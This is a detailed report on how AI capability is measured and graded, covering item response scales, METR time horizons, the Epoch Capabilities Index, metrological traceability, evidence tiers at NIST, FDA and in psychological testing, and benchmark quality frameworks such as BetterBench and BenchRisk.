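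Closely related models can also bias the scale. Suppose they were all trained on data with few chemistry diagrams. Questions about such diagrams will look hard for AI in general, and adding more models from the same family will make the difficulty estimate more precise without correcting it. Later models with different training may answer those questions easily. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists this drift in difficulty among the problems the field has barely begun to address.

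### Linking one test to another

A benchmark builder who replaces old items wants scores on the new form to be comparable with scores on the old one. The usual method is to keep some items on both forms. If the shared items have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old form and −0.3 on the new form, the two scales differ by 0.5. The builder adds 0.5 to every difficulty and ability on the new form, so a model with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 1.5 on the old one.

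This works only if the shared items are equally hard both times. Suppose one of ten shared items leaks into training data before the builder calibrates form B. If the leak makes that item look two units easier, their average difficulty on form B falls from −0.3 to −0.5 and the correction rises to 0.7. Every model that takes form B then scores 0.2 too high, including models that never saw the leaked item. Rewording an item, moving it to a different test setup or changing its time limit can have the same effect.

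Items that work differently for different model families are harder to deal with. An item that requires a particular format for tool calls may be easy for one vendor's models and hard for another's, even when the models are equally able overall. If mostly the first vendor's models took form A and mostly the second's took form B, the effect of the format would be counted as a difference between the forms. The builder can check for this by estimating item difficulties separately for each family and comparing them item by item. If only a few items stand out, the builder can drop them. If half of the items shift one way and half the other, the builder cannot tell from the data alone which half is stable.

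The correction that links two test forms has its own margin of error, which builders should publish alongside the margin for the model's score. If the shift between forms varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.4, 20 shared items determine the correction to within about 0.18, and five determine it to within about 0.35.

Tests with no items in common can still be linked through models evaluated on both, but each model must have the same setup each time. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much between setups that linking tests by its name alone could join two quite different scales.

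### Three kinds of reference point

Linking keeps a scale stable without giving its numbers a meaning. A buyer cannot do much with an ability of 1.5 until someone ties the scale to something familiar. Three current methods use different references:

| Method | Reference point | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | How long people take on the tasks | Minutes or hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Two earlier AI models | One number, with 150 for GPT-5 |
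| General Scales | Written descriptions of how demanding an item is | A level for each kind of demand |

### Human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method. An AI's 50% time horizon is the time people typically need for tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

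The current steps are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They choose software and settings for the AI on a small development set, then run it six times on each task in a larger test set. Programs and people look for runs in which the AI cheated, and several reviewers settle the doubtful cases. Finally, the researchers fit a curve for the AI's chance of success *p* on a task that takes people *t* minutes:

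$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

With invented values of 4.2 for *α* and 0.6 for *β*, the right-hand side is zero when log₂ *t* is 7, so the 50% horizon is 128 minutes. The 80% horizon is 26 minutes, because the log odds have to reach 1.39. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

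The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it completes. Its chance of success on a particular two-hour task can also be well above or below even. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

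### The range of METR's tasks

Long tasks are scarce. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique by shash42 (2025), pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the leading models' time horizons then fell. The topics of those tasks were also public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on them, even unintentionally. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By the usual formula, a 50% success rate on 31 tasks still has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

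METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the larger suite nearly saturated. In May, when METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on its chart that measurements above 16 hours with that suite are unreliable.

On 20 November 2026 METR published an update with longer tasks. Its title describes the capabilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The update extends the scale to longer tasks, but the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so the evidence for the upper end of the scale is weaker.

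METR also added tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models design an evaluation for METR's own research, and METR staff judge the designs. None was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". METR has too few of these tasks to say yet how fast models will improve on them.

### Uncertainty in the time horizon

METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, according to a summary of its research note on modelling assumptions. These intervals do not cover mistakes in the analysis. The note itself, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), describes a correction that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and finds that the results depend more on modelling choices as the task suite saturates. One of the method's main authors has warned that many people overstate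 its precision (*Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, METR, 2026).

The usual calculation also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in them widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The evidence for rapid growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

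A deeper problem is that human time may not measure difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of METR's tasks from the AIs' results and fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time. Difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

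Their curves predicted held-out results better than a straight line on all 12 measures they tried. The gain came largely from GPT-4-era models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models in the data. Plain Rasch abilities, after rescaling, also match METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), so METR's chart may be a good record of ability even where its labels in minutes are doubtful. Nobody knows yet whether the relation stays linear for tasks longer than a day.

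In other fields, the time a task takes humans can be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success on video understanding, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Who the humans are

Any comparison with "human" performance depends on who took the test. METR contracts professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically make about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, an expert's estimate replaces the measured time because too few people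 succeeded or the timings were unusable. ARC Prize tested members of the public, so the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3 represents a different population from the baseline on METR's tasks.

METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An equally skilled person who already knew the code might need far less time.

METR also chose to leave out failed attempts, taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in 2 and 3 hours and two others give up after 8, the task counts as taking √(2 × 3), or about 2.4 hours. This excludes the people who would have needed longest, so hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. That would make the long tasks look too short and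 could also change the doubling time.

Pay and time limits matter for the same reason. Someone paid a fixed fee has a motive to abandon a task that takes too long, while someone paid by the hour has less reason to hurry. A useful baseline report would give the number of people per task, how the builder chose them, their experience, the pay and any bonus for speed, the time limit, and the results of everyone who failed. It would also mark which times are estimates, so that readers could see whether the top of the scale is based on any measured times.

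### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses AI models as the reference points for its index, the ECI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks and links them through models that were tested on several of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the paper and helped write it.

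The formula is a two-parameter item response model in which a whole benchmark takes the place of an item:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
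|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its own difficulty well but soon stops separating stronger ones. WeirdML separates models over a wider range, but less sharply. *A benchmark is a sensor* makes the same point by calculating how precisely each benchmark's score determines a model's ECI. That precision depends on noise as well as slope, and every benchmark is precise over only part of the scale.

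Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. A Bayesian calculation estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, with a separate noise level for each benchmark. Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values for each model with a 90% credible interval. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, so a model at 170 is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These two scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed, and the intervals for all other models give uncertainty relative to them.

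Epoch AI calls an ECI value "an abstract number" and publishes curves that convert it back into an expected score on each benchmark. These curves are the index's most direct predictions. Ho and colleagues also use the index to make simple forecasts of future capabilities, estimate the rate of algorithmic progress, and detect sudden accelerations. Their estimates agree with earlier work.

A single number is sometimes not enough to describe a test taker's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds groups of people to the scale, and because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI, no single order of difficulty fits both. It therefore gives each test taker four abilities. Studies disagree about how many dimensions are needed for AI models alone. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, who developed the General Scales, cite one analysis of benchmark scores that found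 three underlying factors and another that found a single general factor.

Forecasters also convert the ECI into time horizons, which combines the errors of both scales. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such conversions with internal figures from two companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The converted estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

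Part of this gap may come from the units. METR times people who are new to a project, and a job that takes a company's own engineer 16 minutes could take an outsider much longer. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks. Still, a factor of more than 30 is too large to ignore. A company that wants to know what it can delegate should time its own staff on its own work before it relies on either scale.

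### Rated demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) ties its scales to written rubrics. Some rubrics describe rising levels of one demand, such as verbal comprehension, attention or knowledge of a subject. Others cover features that can make an item harder for reasons unrelated to these demands, including its length and how difficult the answer is to guess.

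GPT-4o rates every item on every rubric. The researchers then plot an AI's success against the level of each demand and derive a profile of its abilities from the curves. They also train a separate program, an assessor, on the ratings and past results to predict whether an AI will succeed on an individual item it hasn't been tested on. This prediction is more detailed than those of the ECI, which predicts a model's average on a benchmark already in the index, and METR's curve, which predicts the same chance of success for every task of a given length.

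The approach also avoids the problem of having few or closely related models, because each AI's profile depends only on its own results. A Rasch analysis estimates item difficulties from whichever models took the test.

The uncertainty now lies in the ratings. GPT-4o rates the items as a kind of LLM judge, and if it rates a set of them one level too high, every AI that solves them looks more able than it is. The researchers compare its ratings with people's, try two other language models as raters, and report how the width of the confidence intervals varies by demand and level. They also acknowledge that any list of abilities like theirs reflects a culture. Their list draws on research into human and animal cognition as well as AI, so a rubric could miss whatever makes an item hard specifically for a language model.

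### Could an AI score be traceable?

In metrology, a result is traceable if an unbroken chain of documented calibrations connects it to a reference, with a stated uncertainty at every step. A shop's scale, for example, is checked against a weight that a laboratory has compared with a more accurate one, and so on back to the kilogram.

Standard instruments and units made physical measurements comparable across laboratories. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook *AI Measurement Science* takes this as a model for AI evaluation, which it argues is at a similar point. A builder could calibrate a bank of secret items in one fixed test setup and link every later test form to that bank. Because models improve so fast, old items soon become too easy to serve as links, so a chain that spans several years would need many links, and their errors would add up. If each link has an independent standard error of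 0.1 units, nine links in a row have a combined standard error of 0.3 and a margin of error of about 0.6.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that AI capability has no equivalent of the kilogram or the degree Celsius, a unit that always represents the same difference. Benchmark scores can usually rank models, Lewis argues, but may not show how much better one is than another. In scientific discovery, for instance, going from never succeeding to succeeding occasionally could matter far more than any later improvement in the success rate. The flat stretch in METR's data supports this argument, since equal multiples of human time turned out to be unequal steps in difficulty. A Rasch unit always represents the same change in log odds, but nobody has shown that equal changes in log odds are equal gains in anything users care about.

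This is a strong objection to a universal unit of capability, but traceability does not require one. Engineers measure the hardness of a metal by pressing a standard tip into it with a standard force, and the result is meaningful only within that procedure. An AI score, such as an ability of 1.5, plus or minus 0.6, on a named item bank in a named setup, could be traceable in the same limited sense.

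None of the three current scales has such a chain. METR's reference is a measured time for some tasks and an expert's guess for others. The ECI comes closer in form, because its two anchor models have exact values by definition, much as a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram until 2019. Metrologists could compare copies with the cylinder, but once a vendor withdraws a commercial model, nobody outside the company can rerun it. An open-weight model, kept with a fixed version of the software around it and a stored set of its answers, would make a better anchor.

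## Evidence tiers in metrology, medicine and psychological testing

An anchor model for AI scores would be useful only if someone checked it and stated how far others could rely on it. NIST and its predecessor have done this for physical materials for more than a century. Medical regulators and psychologists also grade their measuring tools, but they differ in what they grade, how much evidence they require and who decides.

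### A grade for each value

NIST sells samples of everyday substances, such as infant formula, whose composition it has measured. A food laboratory can analyse the formula and compare its result with NIST's. If the two differ by more than their uncertainties allow, the laboratory's method is probably faulty.

NIST grades each value for a reference material separately. *Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments of the NIST* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) lists six criteria. The first three are that NIST has defined the property it measured and shown that the material is uniform and that the property stays stable in storage. NIST publishes no value unless all three are met. The other three are accuracy within a stated margin, traceability to a recognised reference such as the international system of units, and documentation good enough for users to trust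 the value for its stated purpose. A value that meets all six is certified. A value that meets the first three but not all of the others is non-certified, which NIST's *SRM Definitions* describes as "a best estimate of the true value".

One certificate can therefore include both certified and non-certified values. Suppose NIST has measured the iron in its infant formula by two independent methods that agree, but has measured one vitamin by a single method whose possible bias nobody has fully investigated. The certificate would list the iron as certified and the vitamin, in a separate section, as non-certified. A single grade for the whole product would either overstate the evidence for the vitamin or understate the evidence for the iron.

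NIST has to explain non-certified values at greater length than certified ones, which Beauchamp and colleagues call ironic. For a non-certified value, it has to describe how it measured the value, what the number represents and what the uncertainty covers. For many certified values, it can leave out the procedure because any sound method should give the same answer. The exceptions are properties that a procedure defines, such as the hardness of a metal, where the certificate has to identify the procedure. A certificate for an AI score would likewise have to identify the test setup.

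Until July 2020, NIST had two grades below "certified". A "reference value" came with an uncertainty estimate that might be incomplete, and an "information value" came with none. NIST now uses "non-certified" in place of both names. Values without an uncertainty estimate can still appear in a certificate, but only in the descriptive text. The old terms were easy to misread because "reference value" sounds like the highest grade.

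NIST also has three types of product, which NIST's *Reference materials* compares:

| Product | Values it carries | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Reference Material | At least one certified value | Calibrating instruments and validating methods |
| Reference Material | Non-certified values only | Quality control, or developing a method when no certified material exists |
| Research Grade Test Material | Usually none | Several laboratories measure it and compare results |

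Recent test materials include samples for mpox and bird flu. A test material may later become a Reference Material or a Standard Reference Material, depending on the purpose and the money available as well as the results, so a Reference Material is not necessarily a failed Standard Reference Material. Beauchamp and colleagues allow one or two years for evaluating a material and up to three more for the measurements, statistics and documentation.

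NIST's own staff decide when the evidence is sufficient. The certificate gives a period of validity where one is appropriate, and NIST's catalogue marks some products as discontinued or replaced. "Discontinued" means only that NIST has stopped making the product, not that the values were wrong.

### Qualification for one use

A company that wants to sell a medical device in the US has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how well the device works, and FDA reviewers normally have to examine the company's test methods as well as its results. Under the Medical Device Development Tools programme, the FDA makes a yes-or-no decision on whether to qualify a test method or dataset for a stated context of use. Companies can then use a qualified method or dataset in that context without justifying it again.

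The submitter first sends a proposal describing the tool and its intended use, and FDA decides whether the tool suits the programme. In the qualification phase, the submitter provides the evidence and FDA decides whether it supports that use. Drug development tools instead require three submissions: a letter of intent, a qualification plan and a full package. By law, FDA can change or rescind a drug tool's qualification if new information casts doubt on its fitness for the stated use.

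One candidate for the device programme was a dataset for testing AI. In some breast cancers, patients live longer if many immune cells have moved into the tissue around the tumour. Pathologists estimate the density of these cells by eye, and several teams have written programs to do the same. *MDDT Proposal* (Gallas, Amgad and colleagues, November 2019) suggested a shared set of tissue slides with estimates from several pathologists, along with a statistical plan and software to carry it out.

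Under the proposed context of use, the dataset would serve only to compare a program's density estimates in breast cancer with those of pathologists. It would not cover other cancers or show whether doctors make better decisions with the program's help. Within those limits, the developer would not have to find slides or recruit pathologists, and the FDA reviewer could skip the study design and look only at the results.

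*A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen and colleagues, 2020) describes the pilot study. The researchers took 64 slides from one Belgian hospital and marked ten regions on each. In the first round, 19 pathologists made 1,645 evaluations. The pathologists differed notably from one another, the slides came without any patient information, and too few slides showed high densities.

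The main study started in June 2023, according to *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations for Artificial Intelligence*. *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional cohort for a dataset of pathologist annotations* (Garcia, Gardecki and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team collected 122 slides from 105 patients at two American hospitals, this time only from triple-negative breast cancer, which has a poor prognosis. The team prioritized slides with high densities and patients from underrepresented groups. Early feedback from FDA influenced which patient details they collected. Qualification also required images from an FDA-cleared scanner. The team's partners had none, so the team paid another university to scan the slides.

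FDA seems never to have ruled on the application. The 2019 document requested only an informational meeting, and in November 2024 Garcia and colleagues wrote that they still intended to submit the dataset for qualification. On 1 May 2026 FDA published the pilot data in its *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, and it plans to release the final dataset the same way. The catalogue entry does not mention qualification, although FDA's undated page about the project still lists it as the goal. Seven years after the proposal, there is no public record of a qualified tool.

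FDA also states a more modest purpose for the pilot data than the original one. Researchers may use the data to develop statistical methods for cases where experts disagree. FDA warns of "high variability among pathologist annotations", which is a serious flaw in an answer key but useful for studying disagreement.

### Graded reviews of psychological tests

In psychology, outside reviewers grade tests that publishers already sell. Many European reviewers use a form from the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations (EFPA), the latest version of which is the *Model for the Review, Description and Evaluation of Psychological and Educational Tests* (2025). They give separate ratings for the test's rationale and documentation, materials, norms (comparison scores from a reference group), reliability, validity, support for fair use, and computer-generated reports. The possible ratings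 are 0 (the publisher has not provided enough information), 1 (inadequate), 2 (adequate), 3 (good) and 4 (excellent).

A strong rating in one area cannot make up for a failure in another. If a test gets 0 or 1 on anything critical to its safe use, it falls below the minimum standard for its purpose, and reviewers should recommend it only for research or for exceptional use by highly skilled experts. Norms, reliability and validity are critical by default. Missing evidence has the same effect as bad evidence, so a publisher gains nothing by withholding an unfavorable study.

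For reliability, EFPA gives numerical guides. Internal consistency is how well the items in a scale agree with one another.

| Rating | Internal consistency | Same people tested twice, or different raters |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Below 0.70 | Below 0.60 |
| Adequate | 0.70 to 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Good | 0.80 to 0.89 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Excellent | 0.90 or more | 0.80 or more |

For high-stakes decisions such as hiring, every boundary rises by 0.10. A scale with an internal consistency of 0.75 would be adequate for low-stakes use but not for choosing employees.

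EFPA converts these guides into standard errors for tests based on item response models. If abilities in the population have a standard deviation of 1, reliability is roughly 1 minus the square of the standard error, so a reliability of 0.90 corresponds to a standard error of 0.32. Because the standard error varies along the scale, reviewers should judge it at the scores that matter most, such as the pass mark in a hiring test.

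These numbers are conventions, and EFPA offers them "as guides only". It tells reviewers to use their judgement and not to average the ratings. It notes that a coefficient of 0.70 is fine in some conditions and inadequate in others.

The norms can also stop applying when the test changes. EFPA lists several such changes, including new items or instructions, a move from paper to screen, a different time limit, and a change from low to high stakes. For ability tests, the publisher then has to collect new norms or show that the old and new versions are equivalent. Under the same rule, the human baselines for an AI benchmark would need rechecking whenever its builder changed the items, tools or time limits.

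EFPA does not run the reviews itself. In the United Kingdom, two reviewers and two editors assess each test that a publisher voluntarily submits to the British Psychological Society (BPS), which registers tests that meet a certain standard. The Dutch system had been producing ratings for almost 30 years when *The Dutch Review Process for Evaluating the Quality of Psychological Tests* (Evers, Sijtsma and colleagues, 2010) appeared. Reviewers may examine confidential material under a non-disclosure agreement, but the published review must state that the rating depends on evidence users cannot see. Publishers may cite the EFPA model but must not present a good rating as EFPA's endorsement. The review form records the dates of the current and previous reviews, and reviewers can lower the rating for norms if the underlying studies are too old.

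The Buros Center for Testing in Nebraska publishes the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, which Oscar Buros founded in 1938. The yearbook prints signed critical reviews, usually two for each test, so experts can disagree openly. It gives no ratings, so a buyer has to read both reviews.

### Stages of maturity for health questionnaires

Doctors cannot measure pain or fatigue directly, so they ask patients. The US National Institutes of Health funded PROMIS, the Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement Information System, to build better questionnaires. PROMIS (2013) sets out a maturity model with five stages, three of them split in two. A table of 19 yes-or-no criteria shows what each level requires, and each level includes the requirements of those below it.

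| Stage | Criteria met | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | 1 | A definition of the construct, and evidence that the items cover it |
| 1B | 3 | A place in the PROMIS framework; a statement of how many dimensions the items have |
| 2A | 8 | Calibrated items; first checks for items that work differently by age, sex or ethnicity |
| 2B | 9 | A scoring rule |
| 3A | 12 | Comparison with established questionnaires; wider group checks |
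| 3B | 15 | Evidence that scores follow changes in patients; one translation; tests in several diseases |
| 4 | 17 | Evidence for several formats, such as paper and computer; still wider group checks |
| 5 | 19 | More languages; endorsement by an outside body |

Much of the first stage consists of interviews in which at least five people read each item and explain what they take it to mean. The developers dropped the item "I felt tingling", which was meant as a sign of anxiety, after three of five people understood it in a sexual sense. A statistical check might have flagged the item later but could not have shown what was wrong with it.

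In the second stage, calibration, developers give the items to a varied sample of people, usually fit an item response model, and estimate the measurement error along the scale. They also make a first comparison with older questionnaires and revise the items. A newly calibrated questionnaire is still in development. PROMIS considers it suitable for selected research and releases it to the public only at stage 3, after more work on validity and reliability. Use with individual patients may be appropriate from stage 4. AI benchmark builders who advertise a "calibrated" test are claiming a level of evidence below what PROMIS requires for public release.

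The table has no numerical thresholds, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence for each "yes" is good enough. PROMIS presents the model as an aid to developers, and outside approval appears in the table only at stage 5. FDA qualification is one accepted approval. FDA received these standards in August 2017 as part of a briefing package.

Two features of the model would transfer badly to AI. First, wide adoption counts towards stage 5, and developers can show it by searching publication databases. Popularity brings more data but does not make a questionnaire more accurate, and a popular AI benchmark is more likely to have ended up in training data. Second, the model describes only upward moves. The table has no rule for returning a stage 4 questionnaire to stage 2 if it stops working well in a new population.

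### How the systems compare

| | What gets the status | Levels | Who decides | How the status ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A value for one property | Certified, non-certified | NIST staff | The period of validity runs out |
| FDA | A tool for one context of use | Qualified or not | FDA | FDA can rescind it (drug tools) |
| EFPA | Each aspect of a test | 0 to 4 | Reviewers chosen by national bodies | A new review replaces the old one |
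| PROMIS | A questionnaire or set of items | 1A to 5 | Mostly developers, outsiders at stage 5 | No rule for moving down |

In all four systems, the status indicates what users may do with a measurement, and experts have to judge the evidence. EFPA gives the most numbers but treats them as guides. None of the four would grade an AI benchmark as simply "valid".

PROMIS, NIST and EFPA differ in how far they condense the evidence. PROMIS assigns each questionnaire a single stage, which is easy to remember but depends on evidence arriving in a fixed order. A questionnaire with excellent translations and a weak comparison with older instruments does not fit naturally into any stage. NIST and EFPA keep the parts separate. This seems the better approach for AI, because a safety benchmark's ranking of models could then have a higher grade than its unsafe rate.

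Reviewers' independence also varies. EFPA's reviewers judge other people's tests. FDA staff led the work on the pathologist dataset and submitted it to a different office of their own agency. NIST certifies its own measurements, which it can do partly because other laboratories can buy the material and repeat the measurement. Outsiders cannot repeat an AI evaluation if its items are secret or the model has been withdrawn, so they have more reason to want an independent reviewer.

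### Conditions that AI evaluation lacks

Psychologists can spend years validating a test because people change slowly. Average IQ scores have risen by about two or three points a decade, which is enough to make old norms misleading but leaves time to replace them. By contrast, the official ARC-AGI-3 score of OpenAI's models rose by about 55 points within 2026. A NIST material can take five years to develop, and the pathologist dataset has taken seven so far. An AI benchmark that went through either process could be too easy by the time it received its grade.

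An AI model can be easier to test repeatedly than a person. If its weights and software stay fixed, it does not tire or remember earlier sessions, so evaluators can ask it the same question a hundred times. Testing is harder to keep stable over time, because new models constantly arrive and vendors change or withdraw old ones.

Sample size is a harder problem, because AI evaluators may have only a few dozen models, many of them related. EFPA's minimum for an adequate study is 200 people with the simplest item response model, 400 with a two-parameter model and 700 with a three-parameter model. With 200 independent test takers, the margin of error on the difficulty of a medium-hard item would be about 0.28 units, roughly a third of the margin with 25 models.

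It is also unclear what a representative sample of AI models would be. EFPA allows a test to omit norms if its only purpose is to rank the candidates present, provided the manual makes this explicit and nobody draws wider conclusions from the scores. This exception fits many leaderboards. It could cover a buyer comparing five chatbots, but not a regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough, because that decision needs a fixed standard.

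Secrecy matters in only some of these systems. PROMIS can publish its questions because there is no right answer to how tired someone feels. Secrecy does matter for ability tests, and it mattered for the dataset for testing AI. Dudgeon and colleagues wrote that developers should not see validation data before the test, since they might train their programs to pass it. Yet Gallas and colleagues had planned to make the data public, and qualification would not have stopped a developer from training on it.

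Keeping the items private solves only part of the problem. To test a commercial model, an evaluator usually has to send every item to the vendor's servers. The vendor can then keep a copy of all of them, whereas a person who sits an exam may remember a few of the questions. This is presumably why ARC Prize calls the games it uses to test commercial models "semi-private".

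## Levels of evidence proposed for AI benchmarks

Official guidance on AI evaluation describes good practice for people who run tests, but it has no counterpart to NIST's certified values or the stages of PROMIS. Researchers and companies have proposed ways to score or grade benchmarks, and some of these could be the basis for levels of evidence.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on benchmark evaluations, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The outline has three groups of practices, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results, but it includes no tiers.

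The draft of NIST AI 800-2 focuses on what models can do. Princeton University asked NIST to treat an AI system's reliability as a separate goal of evaluation. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked for advice on evaluations meant for certification, because regulators, insurers and credentialing bodies increasingly use the results.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network links AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

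The network wants evaluators to define the construct before testing, check an LLM judge against people on a representative sample, run each item several times, report uncertainty and number every version of the evaluation. It also recommends splitting the items into three sets: two to five items for exploring, 70% to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. The split keeps tuning from inflating the final score but makes that score less precise, because it is based on fewer items. On a 500-item benchmark, a 20% share leaves 100 items for the final score, and the margin of error on a score of 80% grows from 3.5 points to 7.8. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that very large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning.

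The guidance is for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It does not cover building a benchmark, interpreting the results, testing safeguards or behavioural tendencies, or most of what is specific to agents. It has no tiers and sets no minimum for how well a judge must agree with people. An evaluator who follows it will measure that agreement but will not learn whether a kappa of 0.5, for example, is good enough. That question also matters for regulation because, as the network points out, the EU's code of practice requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

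NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026) is another draft, which was open for comment until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework is a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own goals. An assessment is made up of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. The framework's abstract mentions no grades for the tests used in an assessment. In November NIST added a draft on a different kind of evaluation, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is short for super intelligence, the US government's current name for AI, and uplift is how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task.

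### BetterBench

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024), by researchers at Stanford and Northeastern universities, scores AI benchmarks on 46 criteria across the stages of design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. The researchers drew the criteria from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. At least two of the researchers reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its scores. They averaged the scores for each stage and considered an average of 10 or more reasonably good.

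BetterBench applied its criteria to 24 benchmarks. They scored lowest on the implementation stage, with an average of 6.2. Fourteen came without repeated runs or any measure of uncertainty, and 17 had no easy script for reproducing the original results. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Anthropic had reported results on both when it introduced Claude 3, without mentioning the difference in quality.

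Because the design score is an average, a benchmark can score well despite a serious gap. One of the 14 design criteria is that someone has validated the automatic scorer. A benchmark with the full 15 points on the other 13 criteria and 0 on this one would average 13.9, well above the 10 that counts as good. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights make it possible to game the score. They also leave out construct validity, since judging it would take experts in each field, and describe their assessment as a minimum quality check.

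### BenchRisk

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, start from what could mislead someone who relies on a score. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 failure modes and 196 mitigations, which are practices that make a failure less likely or less harmful. Each failure mode has a severity *s* between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1. If a mitigation *m* reduces the likelihood by a fraction *a* and the severity by a fraction *b*, the benchmark earns the risk it has removed:

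$$\text{points} = s - s\prod_{m}(1-a_m)(1-b_m)$$

For example, developers may be able to run a benchmark as often as they like, which helps them tune a model to it. This failure mode has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, restricts such runs, which reduces the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.8 − 0.24, or 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such restriction and earns no points. A second mitigation that halved the remaining likelihood would reduce AILuminate's remaining risk to 0.12.

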